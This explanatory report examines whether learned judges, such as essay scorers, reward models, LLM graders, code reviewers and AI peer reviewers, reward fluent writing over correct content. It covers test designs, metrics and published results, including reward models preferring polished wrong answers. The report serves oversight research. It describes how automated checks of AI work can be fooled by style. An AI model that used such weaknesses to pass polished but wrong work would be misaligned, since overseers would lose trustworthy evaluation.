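# Do learned judges mistake fluency for correctness? Evidence from chat, essays, code and peer review

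## What learned judges are and what the question asks

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores, ranks or accepts work done by people or by other models. Testing agencies use learned judges to mark essays, and AI developers use them to grade chatbot answers. Software teams and scientific conferences have begun to use their reviews alongside those of human reviewers. A learned judge gets its standard from training data, often from examples of work that people had already scored or compared, whereas a calculator or a proof checker follows a procedure that somebody wrote down. Those people responded to how the work read as well as to whether it was right, and the model may have learned to do the same.

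Suppose a learned judge has to score two answers to a school arithmetic question: "A coat costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" One answer reads, in full, "100. its 80 divided by 0.8". The other reads: "To find the original price, we reverse the discount. Since the shop took 20 per cent off, we add 20 per cent back: £80 × 1.20 = £96. The coat therefore originally cost £96." The short answer is right, and the long one is wrong because the discount was 20 per cent of the original price, and £96 less 20 per cent is £76.80, not £80. But the long answer is better punctuated and better organised, and it sounds confident. The question is which answer the judge would score higher.

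A strong current model is unlikely to get this sum wrong, but models can fail on harder checks. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model judged a wrong answer to a question about a picture. Given the answer alone, the model called it "definitely incorrect". Given the same picture, question and answer with a plausible explanation attached, it called the answer "definitely correct".

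### The kinds of judge

Essay scorers, which assign marks to students' writing, are the oldest kind of learned judge. The *e-rater® Scoring Engine* from ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, measures features such as vocabulary, organisation and the proportion of grammatical errors, then uses a statistical model to estimate a score from them. ETS has paired the engine with human markers in high-stakes tests, and the engine also provides feedback in practice tests and classroom exercises. ETS recommends it for essays "scored for writing quality rather than correctness of claims". Newer scorers use neural networks, and *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, 2021) describes states and language-testing agencies relying on them for decisions from college applications to visa approvals.

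A reward model takes in a request and an answer and returns a numerical score, usually without an explanation. Developers train it on preferences, which are records of which of two answers a rater chose. They then use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model's criteria come from its training data, so a user cannot change them by rewording an instruction.

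An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade. The prompt holds the question, one or more answers, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer, a trusted solution for comparison. The model returns a score for a single answer, a choice between two or a ranking of several, often with written reasons. The user can read the criteria, but they don't determine how the model decides that an answer is "accurate", which it learns in training. Researchers use these judges to compare systems. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed conference papers on text generation and found LLM judges in 46 per cent of those from 2025, against 43 per cent for human evaluation. Only 16 per cent of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings.

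Code-review models check proposed changes to a program. Some receive only the changed lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built at OpenAI that can also search the rest of the codebase and run code. It comments on suspected faults, but its developers want a comment only when the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the harm of a false alarm. A reviewer tuned this way leaves out doubtful cases, so a review with no comments is weak evidence that the code is right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They want the automated checks that help train a code-writing model to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

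An AI code reviewer's verdict can also affect whether a project accepts a change. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a project requires. The option is off by default, and administrators decide whether to turn it on and for which files.

Automated peer reviewers take in a research paper and write a review, sometimes with a score. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI-written review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately limited role for these reviews. They carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, and the people deciding on each paper read them alongside the human reviews. Several readers therefore have a chance to catch a mistake in such a review before it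 does harm, whereas a reward model's mistakes go straight into the training of another system.

### Fluency and correctness

In this report, fluency means the surface qualities of a text that can vary while its content stays the same: grammar, flow, organisation, formatting, length, vocabulary and confident tone. Many researchers define it more narrowly. The grading prompt in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) limits it to text that is "grammatical, clear, and easy to follow". In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to ignore length, register and tidy formatting, and add that a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent. The wider definition is more useful here because a judge might reward any of these properties even when the content is no better. A longer answer often contains more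 information, so it counts as a more fluent version of a shorter one only if the added words are padding.

Psychologists also use "fluency" for the ease a reader feels in taking something in, which they call processing fluency. *Illusory implications* connects this feeling with people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. A model can inherit the effects of this feeling from human ratings without having the feeling itself.

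Correctness means that the content is right by a standard independent of the judge, such as a test, a proof, a reference answer or an expert's verification. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for recording how researchers ran their evaluations, distinguishes correctness from what it calls goodness. One can state in general when an output is as correct as it can be, but for goodness one can only say which of two outputs is better. The price of the coat is a matter of correctness, and the elegance of the explanation is a matter of goodness.

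The independent standard differs by field. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, which tests can establish in part. An essay is correct if its claims are true and its reasoning is valid. Research papers are harder to judge because there is no known answer to check a new finding against, so Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, use soundness instead. They define a finding as sound if the conclusions beneath it are sound and jointly support it. Each conclusion needs sound results that jointly support it, and each result needs a method that follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A paper that measures a correlation and claims a cause is unsound, however well it is written, because its results don't support its conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych therefore treat soundness and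 convincingness as independent.

Correctness can be hard to separate from clarity and completeness. The correctness prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) tells the judge to ignore style and length, but also to take points off for ambiguity and missing key information. Under those rules, a longer and clearer answer can deserve its higher mark.

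Claims of authority or correctness inside a text are separate from its fluency. Suppose the £96 answer had ended, "I have checked this against the shop's price list." That statement is either true or false, and a judge with grounds to trust it would be right to give it weight. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, constructed an example in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that is over the user's budget, then falsely says that it rechecked the budget evidence and confirmed the choice. Catalogues of judges' failings also separate such claims from fluency. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists authority bias separately from the bias towards long answers, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) distinguishes authority cues from both eloquence and formatting. The difference between a claim and a confident tone can be small. "The price was clearly £96" is tone, while "I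 verified that the price was £96" is a claim. The explanation in the picture example also goes beyond polish, because it gave reasons for the answer, which a judge ought to count if they are good.

A rubric may also rightly reward qualities other than correctness. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. If two answers are both right, a judge following that prompt should score the clearer one higher, as a teacher would. Clear writing is also useful to readers because it makes errors easier to find. But it is a mistake to treat the combined score as a measure of accuracy, because a score of 7 doesn't show how many of the points were for clarity.

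### Two ways to pass polished wrong work

A judge has fluency bias if changing fluency changes its verdict while correctness stays fixed. It is insensitive to errors if changing correctness while fluency stays fixed has little or no effect on its verdict. The two problems can occur separately, as an example with invented scores shows. Two judges score four versions of the coat answer out of ten, with a pass mark of 6.

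| Version of the answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| £100, plain | 6 | 7 |
| £100, polished | 10 | 7 |
| £96, plain | 3 | 7 |
| £96, polished | 7 | 7 |

Both judges pass the polished wrong answer with a 7. Judge A has a fluency bias because polish adds four points to its score whether the price is right or wrong. It also detects the error, which lowers its score by three points in either style, so the polished wrong answer ends up one point above the plain right one. Judge B has no fluency bias and passes the wrong answer because it doesn't detect the error.

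A test that rewrites the prose but keeps the price the same would reveal Judge A's flaw and miss Judge B's, while a test that changes only the price would do the reverse. Rewriting every answer in the same plain style before scoring would fix Judge A's flaw but wouldn't help Judge B, which needs a way to find the mistake, such as a reference answer or a calculator.

Some experiments vary fluency and correctness separately. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserts true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning that a judge receives, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This interrupts the flow without adding anything false. In another version, the paper changes 365 to 100, which adds a falsehood while keeping the interruption the same. In essay-scoring research, Singla calls a scorer overstable when large changes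 in content barely move the score, and oversensitive when small changes move it a lot. Overstability is close to insensitivity to errors, but it also covers content changes that introduce no errors. Oversensitivity is broader than fluency bias because the small changes need not be stylistic.

A judge may also pass too much wrong work because it is lenient. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how different sound and flawed work look to the judge, and the criterion is how good work must look to pass. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Raising Judge A's pass mark to 8 would keep out the polished wrong answer but would also reject the plain right one. Changing the pass mark doesn't help with Judge B, because it accepts either all four versions or none.

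### When good writing is evidence

Fluency can be useful evidence of correctness. In exams written without help, students who understand the subject often explain it better, and an author who proofreads has probably checked the figures as well. Suppose that 80 per cent of right answers read well, but only 40 per cent of wrong ones do. If right and wrong answers are equally numerous, a well-written answer has a two-in-three chance of being right. Someone with no time to check the content would do better to rely on fluency than to guess at random.

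However, fluency is evidence of correctness only in collections where right answers read well more often than wrong ones. If 95 per cent of both right and wrong answers read well, good prose carries no information, and a judge that still treats it as doubling the odds of correctness will be overconfident about nearly every answer. Text from language models comes close to this condition. Developers train models on examples curated for polish and structure, as Anand and colleagues note, so the prose tends to be smooth whether or not the content is correct. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers now use fluency much less as a criterion for evaluating dialogue systems, probably because modern systems are already fluent. A student who has an AI system tidy up a muddled essay also breaks the link between good prose and correct content.

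Surface cues can also be accidents of how a dataset was assembled. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluEval QA, a question-answering benchmark in which the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. A judge that had learned only to favour short answers would score very well on this benchmark, but worse than chance on a dataset where the right answers were longer.

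How much a judge should rely on such a cue depends on whether it can check the content. Once it has divided 80 by 0.8, the punctuation adds no useful evidence. When it cannot check the content, it has little besides style to judge by, and its users may not be able to check either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) remarks that a fluent, well-structured answer is what a non-expert is least equipped to second-guess. A judge therefore has the most reason to rely on fluency where checking is hardest. Those are also the cases where a trustworthy judge would be most valuable for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly.

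## How to test whether a judge follows fluency or correctness

If the right answers in a test set are also the better-written ones, a judge can do well by following either correctness or fluency. To find out which one it follows, a tester needs four versions of each item, like the four coat answers in the previous section: right and polished, right and plain, wrong and polished, and wrong and plain.

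### The procedure

The tester first has to establish which answers are right without consulting the judge. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, used unit tests for programs, known solutions for mathematics problems, and human verification for factual answers. The right and wrong answers to each of these questions came from the same model. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, so a reward model could pass by recognising the stronger model's style.

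The tester then writes the four versions, starting with a right one and a wrong one that differ only in the error and whatever follows from it. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat has the word "entanglement" where the right one has "superposition", and every other word is the same. The tester then writes a polished and a plain form of each. The plain form should keep every claim and every step of the reasoning, which is hard. Liu and colleagues made their short answers by having GPT-4o summarise the long ones, which cut the right answers to the chat questions from an average of 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40. A judge that prefers the longer version of such a pair may be rewarding information that the summary left out.

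The third step is to check the edits, preferably with readers who have not seen the judge's verdicts. They should confirm that the wrong version is wrong, that its polished form still contains the mistake, and that the error has not made the prose less fluent. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), people read 50 contradictions that a model had planted in research papers and found that 34 per cent did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences. A judge that responded only to flow could have reacted to some of those errors without detecting the contradiction.

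Readers may also disagree about the edits. Dycke and Gurevych had three language-technology researchers check edits meant to damage the reasoning of papers. The researchers judged that 90.2 per cent of the edits did so and that 79.4 per cent changed nothing else. But their agreement on whether an edit damaged the reasoning was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 90.2 per cent figure is uncertain.

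The judge then scores each version separately, without any information about the others. A judge that compares two answers should be given each pair in both orders, since some judges favour an answer because of its position.

Finally, the tester estimates the effect of correctness as the average difference between right and wrong versions in the same style, and the effect of fluency as the average difference between polished and plain versions that are equally correct. Both comparisons are made within one item, so it doesn't matter that some questions are harder than others. The four versions of an item are not independent observations, so margins of error should reflect the number of items. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled whole papers to calculate the margins of error in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

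Running the test on a judge whose behaviour is already known also helps. Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score, then confirmed that their measurements picked up the difference. If the measurements had missed it, a finding of "no effect" for a real reviewer could have meant only that they were too coarse.

### A worked example

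The mean scores below, out of ten, are illustrative.

| | Polished | Plain | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Wrong | 7.4 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Gain from being right | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

This judge adds 0.8 points for correctness and 1.3 for polish, so it scores a polished wrong answer half a point above a plain right one. The gain from polish is the same in both rows here. If polish added 0.3 points to right answers and 2.3 to wrong ones, the average gain would still be 1.3, but the judge would be far more dangerous. A tester should therefore report the gain for each row as well as the average.

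The ordinary way to evaluate the same judge is to draw one right and one wrong answer at random and see which scores higher. If we assume for simplicity that every answer gets exactly the score of its cell, the judge goes wrong only when the right answer is plain and the wrong one is polished.

Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer only when it is polished and the right one is not. If 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones are polished, this happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of pairs, so the judge's accuracy is 96 per cent. If polish is independent of correctness and half of all answers have it, accuracy falls to 75 per cent. If all the wrong answers and none of the right ones are polished, accuracy is zero. The judge's accuracy on the first collection is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the third.

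A uniformly polished collection can also hide the bias. If 95 per cent of right answers and 95 per cent of wrong ones are polished, the judge picks the right answer in about 95 per cent of pairs, because the two answers usually match in style and the 0.8 points determine which scores higher. Real scores would scatter around the cell means, so real percentages would be less extreme but would move in the same direction.

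Accuracy is how often the judge prefers the right answer. Liu and colleagues call it normal accuracy when both answers have the same style, easy accuracy when the right answer has the more attractive style, and hard accuracy when the wrong one does. The judge in the example has easy and normal accuracies of 100 per cent and a hard accuracy of zero. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each.

Hard accuracy needs to be read alongside the other two, because a judge that ignores style but cannot detect errors will score about 50 per cent on all three. The measure also depends on which style the researchers treat as more attractive. Liu and colleagues ranked long answers above short ones and formatted answers above plain text. A judge that prefers short answers would be just as biased as one that prefers long answers, but it would do well on their hard pairs and badly on their easy ones.

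### When the judge only says pass or fail

Many judges accept or reject work without giving a score. Two rates then describe them. The true positive rate is the share of right items that the judge passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that it passes. (In studies where the judge's job is to find errors, a "positive" is usually an error found, so the terms swap meaning.)

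With a pass mark of 7, the judge in the worked example would accept every polished answer and reject every plain one. Its false acceptance rate would be 100 per cent for polished wrong answers and zero for plain ones. An overall rate would depend on the mix of polished and plain wrong answers, so the tester should report a separate rate for each style.

Overall accuracy can hide a high false acceptance rate when wrong items are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check comments that models had written to help students fix 366 faulty programs. Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. The judges still looked accurate because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid.

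In the table, the second judge has rates of exactly 96 and 75 per cent. The third has the rates that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best of the 14 at rejecting invalid comments and the worst at passing valid ones. The remaining columns follow from those rates by arithmetic.

| Judge | True positive rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy, 7.5% wrong | Kappa, 7.5% wrong | Kappa, half wrong | Balanced accuracy |
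|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Lenient | 96% | 75% | 90.7% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 68.7% |

Of the three judges, the one that always outputs "valid" has the highest accuracy, and the one that catches the most mistakes has the lowest.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. Its formula is

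$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge agrees with the true labels, and $p_e$ is the share on which it would agree if it handed out the same number of passes and fails at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the lenient judge, $p_o$ is 0.907 and $p_e$ is 0.878, which gives 0.029 divided by 0.122, or 0.24. The rubber stamp gets exactly zero.

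Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on one benchmark. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, partly because the raw figure excludes ties.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common wrong items are. In the table, the lenient judge has a slightly higher kappa than Gemini 2.5 Pro when 7.5 per cent of items are wrong, but a much lower one when half are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues for using balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of the share of right items passed and the share of wrong items rejected, so it doesn't change with the mix of right and wrong items. The paper adds that kappa was designed to compare two raters when neither is known to be correct, whereas a judge can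 be compared directly with the truth. But balanced accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, so for someone deciding whether to let a judge approve code, the false acceptance rate is more useful on its own than as part of an average.

A high false acceptance rate also makes bad systems look almost as good as good ones. The share of a system's answers that a judge passes is, on average, θ times the judge's true positive rate plus (1 − θ) times its false acceptance rate, where θ is the share of answers that are right (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The lenient judge would pass 94.4 per cent of the answers from a system that is right 92.5 per cent of the time, and 85.5 per cent from one that is right half the time.

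*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a tester who has measured the two rates can correct for this and estimate the true share. The correction assumes that the rates carry over to the new system's answers. But if the new system's wrong answers are more polished than the ones in the calibration set, a judge biased toward fluency will accept more of them than the correction allows for, and the corrected figure will still be too high.

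### Rewriting both versions

Most testers use a language model to produce the polished and plain versions, because rewriting thousands of answers by hand is expensive. But models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with film reviews and a feature that should not affect a reward model's score, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points.

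Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite kept the corrected spelling. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the difference between them was zero, which is the right answer. When they increased the share of misspelt words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

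To measure fluency in this way, the tester has a model polish a plain answer and then make the polished version plain again. If the answer was polished to begin with, the model makes it plain first and then polishes it again. In both cases, the effect of polish is the score of the polished rewrite minus the score of the plain rewrite, without using the original. The tester then averages this effect over all the answers.

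Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The vowel test satisfies the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions. The first assumption is less safe for fluency, because a model told to polish an answer may add an explanation, and a model told to make it plainer may drop a qualification. One change adds content and the other removes it, so they don't cancel out.

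Double rewriting can also remove a planted mistake. If the first rewrite changes an incorrect £96 to the correct £100, both rewrites are right, and the pair can't be used to test how the judge treats wrong work. Someone has to check every rewritten answer against the ground truth again.

Even so, the method can change conclusions. Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used it to study five features of style in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They also asked people to choose between the same pairs of answers, which gave a human baseline for each preference.

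### Errors that nobody could find in the text

A judge may pass a wrong answer because it cannot see the evidence against it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had retrieved three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the cost could not be determined from the passages. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot.

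A careful human reader with the same material would also have passed the reply, which was fluent and suitably cautious, so the first three verdicts should not be attributed to fluency bias. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger comparison on claims with known labels, where supplying the source text raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Before counting an item against a judge, the tester should ask whether an expert could have found the error from what the judge received.

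Omissions are a difficult case. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the task harder by deleting important passages as well as altering others. Seven errors, all of them deletions, were missed by every system. One deletion removed a paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this. He may be right, but a missing statement is a reason to ask a question, not proof that anything is wrong with the study. Testers would do better to report omissions separately from false statements.

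### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are very useful because the tester knows exactly where they are, but they may not resemble the errors people and models make on their own.

Teo and colleagues tested their own reviewing system on both planted and real errors. It caught more than 70 per cent of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it found 16 or 26 per cent of the errors, depending on how closely its comment had to match the stated reason for withdrawal. The two results are not directly comparable, because the planted errors were in papers from AI conferences, for which the system was designed, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Still, the difference is too large to treat the detection rate for planted errors as a forecast of the rate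 for real ones.

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84 per cent of the model's submissions for human ones and rated their errors as more plausible than those of real students (4.27 against 3.78). But the model's errors were less varied. Nearly half were in a logical condition and another fifth were at a boundary, while more than a quarter of the real submissions contained errors that fitted none of the study's categories. Asking people whether a planted error looks natural is therefore a weak check, because each error may look natural while the whole set leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice.

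Dycke and Gurevych accept that their constructed errors probably differ from real ones. They argue that a reviewer that doesn't react to planted flaws under controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, though one that does react may still fail on them. This is reasonable as long as the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones. The argument is less convincing for deletions like Litvak's, which may be harder to notice than an ordinary slip in a calculation.

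The paper that receives the planted error may already contain mistakes. If a judge reports one of those instead of the planted error, an automatic scorer will mark the judge wrong. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this problem by using only papers accepted by a leading conference, though accepted papers can still contain mistakes. They also chose recent papers, so that the judges were less likely to have been trained on the originals.

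### False alarms

A judge that flags everything will catch every planted error. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers, about 70 per paper, and caught 66 of the 100 errors. The weakest tool made 125 comments and caught 30. Litvak notes that the more successful systems generally raised more issues. Without knowing how many of the comments were sound, we can't tell how much of the difference in errors caught was due to skill.

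One solution is to give the judge a clean copy too. For each paper, Zubeldia and colleagues prepared one copy with no planted errors and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a figure in the abstract that differed from the one in the text in its second decimal place, to blatant, such as a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Since even a clean copy can contain real mistakes, they also checked the complaints about it before counting them as false. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. The check of complaints about mathematics is open to criticism because it used a component of the researchers' own reviewing system, which was one of the systems being compared.

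The other approach is to have people check what the judge reports. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers reviewed 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 per cent. The same checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. The two percentages are much more informative together than either is alone, although the first concerns natural errors and the second planted ones.

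How much false alarms matter depends on how rare real errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented references in papers, gives the share of flags that are correct as

$$\frac{d \times r}{d \times r + f \times (1 - r)}$$

where $d$ is the share of invented references that the tool flags, $f$ is the share of genuine references that it flags, and $r$ is the share of all references that are invented. If 2 per cent are invented, 24 out of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. The formula implies that the model was about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a genuine one. On a test set with equal numbers of both, two thirds of its flags would have been correct, and it would have seemed fairly useful.

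### Deciding whether the judge found the error

Because reviews are long, testers usually use a second model to decide whether a comment refers to the planted error. This model is also a learned judge, so it can make the same mistakes the test is meant to measure. For instance, it can count a well-phrased complaint as correct when the complaint is close to the error but doesn't identify it.

The matching model can also be too strict. One withdrawn paper that Teo and colleagues used had a flaw in Lemma 9, according to its authors. The review said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", and singled out the algorithm in Lemma 9. The matching model did not count this as an exact match. When Teo and colleagues allowed similar complaints to count, every system's score rose, and two of the four systems changed places in the ranking. On papers with no planted errors,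 their matching model correctly reported no match 99.9 per cent of the time, but it detected only 86.8 per cent of the cases in which their system had found the error.

Zubeldia and colleagues took the majority verdict of three models from different companies. All three agreed in 93.5 per cent of cases, but models can agree and still be wrong, and the comparison with a human annotator covered only one paper.

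*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports a more convincing check. Two security researchers separately examined 50 reported vulnerabilities without seeing the matching model's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the model agreed with them on 48. In the other two, the model had rejected a genuine match. The study team then reviewed every match the model had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one that was wrong.

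## Judges of chat answers and factual questions

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on RM-Bench, which has more than 1,300 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each question has a right answer and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, three each for easy, normal and hard accuracy.

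### Reward models and attractive wrong answers

In one small example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same explanation with one wrong word. A third version, which repeated the mistake and added the closing clause "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", scored 4.66. The mistake lowered the score by only 0.01, while the added clause, which explains nothing, raised it by 0.19.

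The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of the models tested, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

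The four models' accuracies are within about seven points of each other when the styles match, but their hard accuracies span 35 points. Normal accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how they handle a well-presented mistake. SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy of the 20 leading models, but it does worse on easy pairs than on hard ones. It seems to favour the less elaborate answer, so part of its high hard accuracy comes from that bias.

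Style had the most influence where the models were worst at finding errors. Over all nine comparisons, the Skywork model was right 95.7 per cent of the time on safety questions, where typically one answer helps and the other refuses. It was right 60.6 per cent of the time in mathematics and 54.5 per cent in code, and its hard accuracy in those subjects was 28.4 and 30.7 per cent. Its combined hard accuracy of 46.6 per cent therefore understates the problem for anyone using it to check calculations or programs. Some of the shortened right answers may have lost useful working, but if correctness is the standard, a right answer with a missing step is still better than a wrong one.

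Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep an answer's length from affecting its correctness score. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

These results are from 2024 and don't describe current reward models. Newer scores on the same questions also need careful interpretation. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as which was more specific, and then fitted a weighted sum of those comparisons to the correct labels. On their sample of RM-Bench pairs, the sum predicted the labels almost perfectly for several judges, which they attribute to the clear differences in style. A model trained on such pairs could learn which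 style tends to go with the right answer and score well without checking whether the answers are correct.

### Preferences and correctness as standards

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges, ranging from GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges made about 541,000 judgements on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs from open-ended conversations, labelled with the answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

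On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench the range was 0.27 to 0.88, and raw agreement with the labels ran from 64.5 to 96.4 per cent. The last column of the table below gives the share of JudgeBench pairs on which the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Verdict changes with order |
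|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 67.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 66.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 75.1% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 95.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 96.4% | 2.0% |

Agreement with human preferences is a poor guide to whether a judge can find a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on agreement, ahead of GPT-5.4, but on JudgeBench it ranks 20th out of 21 and GPT-5.4 ranks ninth. Judges get similar scores on agreement partly because people disagree about which of two acceptable answers is better, so even an excellent judge can't match all of their choices.

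A judge that picks a different answer when the order changes has no consistent verdict on which one is right. GPT-4o-mini did this on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs. Repeating a test in the same order wouldn't reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs in the same order, but it changed 36.7 per cent of them when the answers were swapped.

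Norman and colleagues didn't vary the style of the JudgeBench answers, so a wrong verdict could come from a missed error or from a preference for the wrong answer's style. They also switched off or limited the models' written reasoning where they could, to keep the comparison fair. Judges that reason at length before answering might do better.

### What a length correlation can show

Norman and colleagues also correlated the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the two answers in each pair. The highest correlation for any judge was 0.0103, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.02, so none of the 21 values is distinguishable from zero. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

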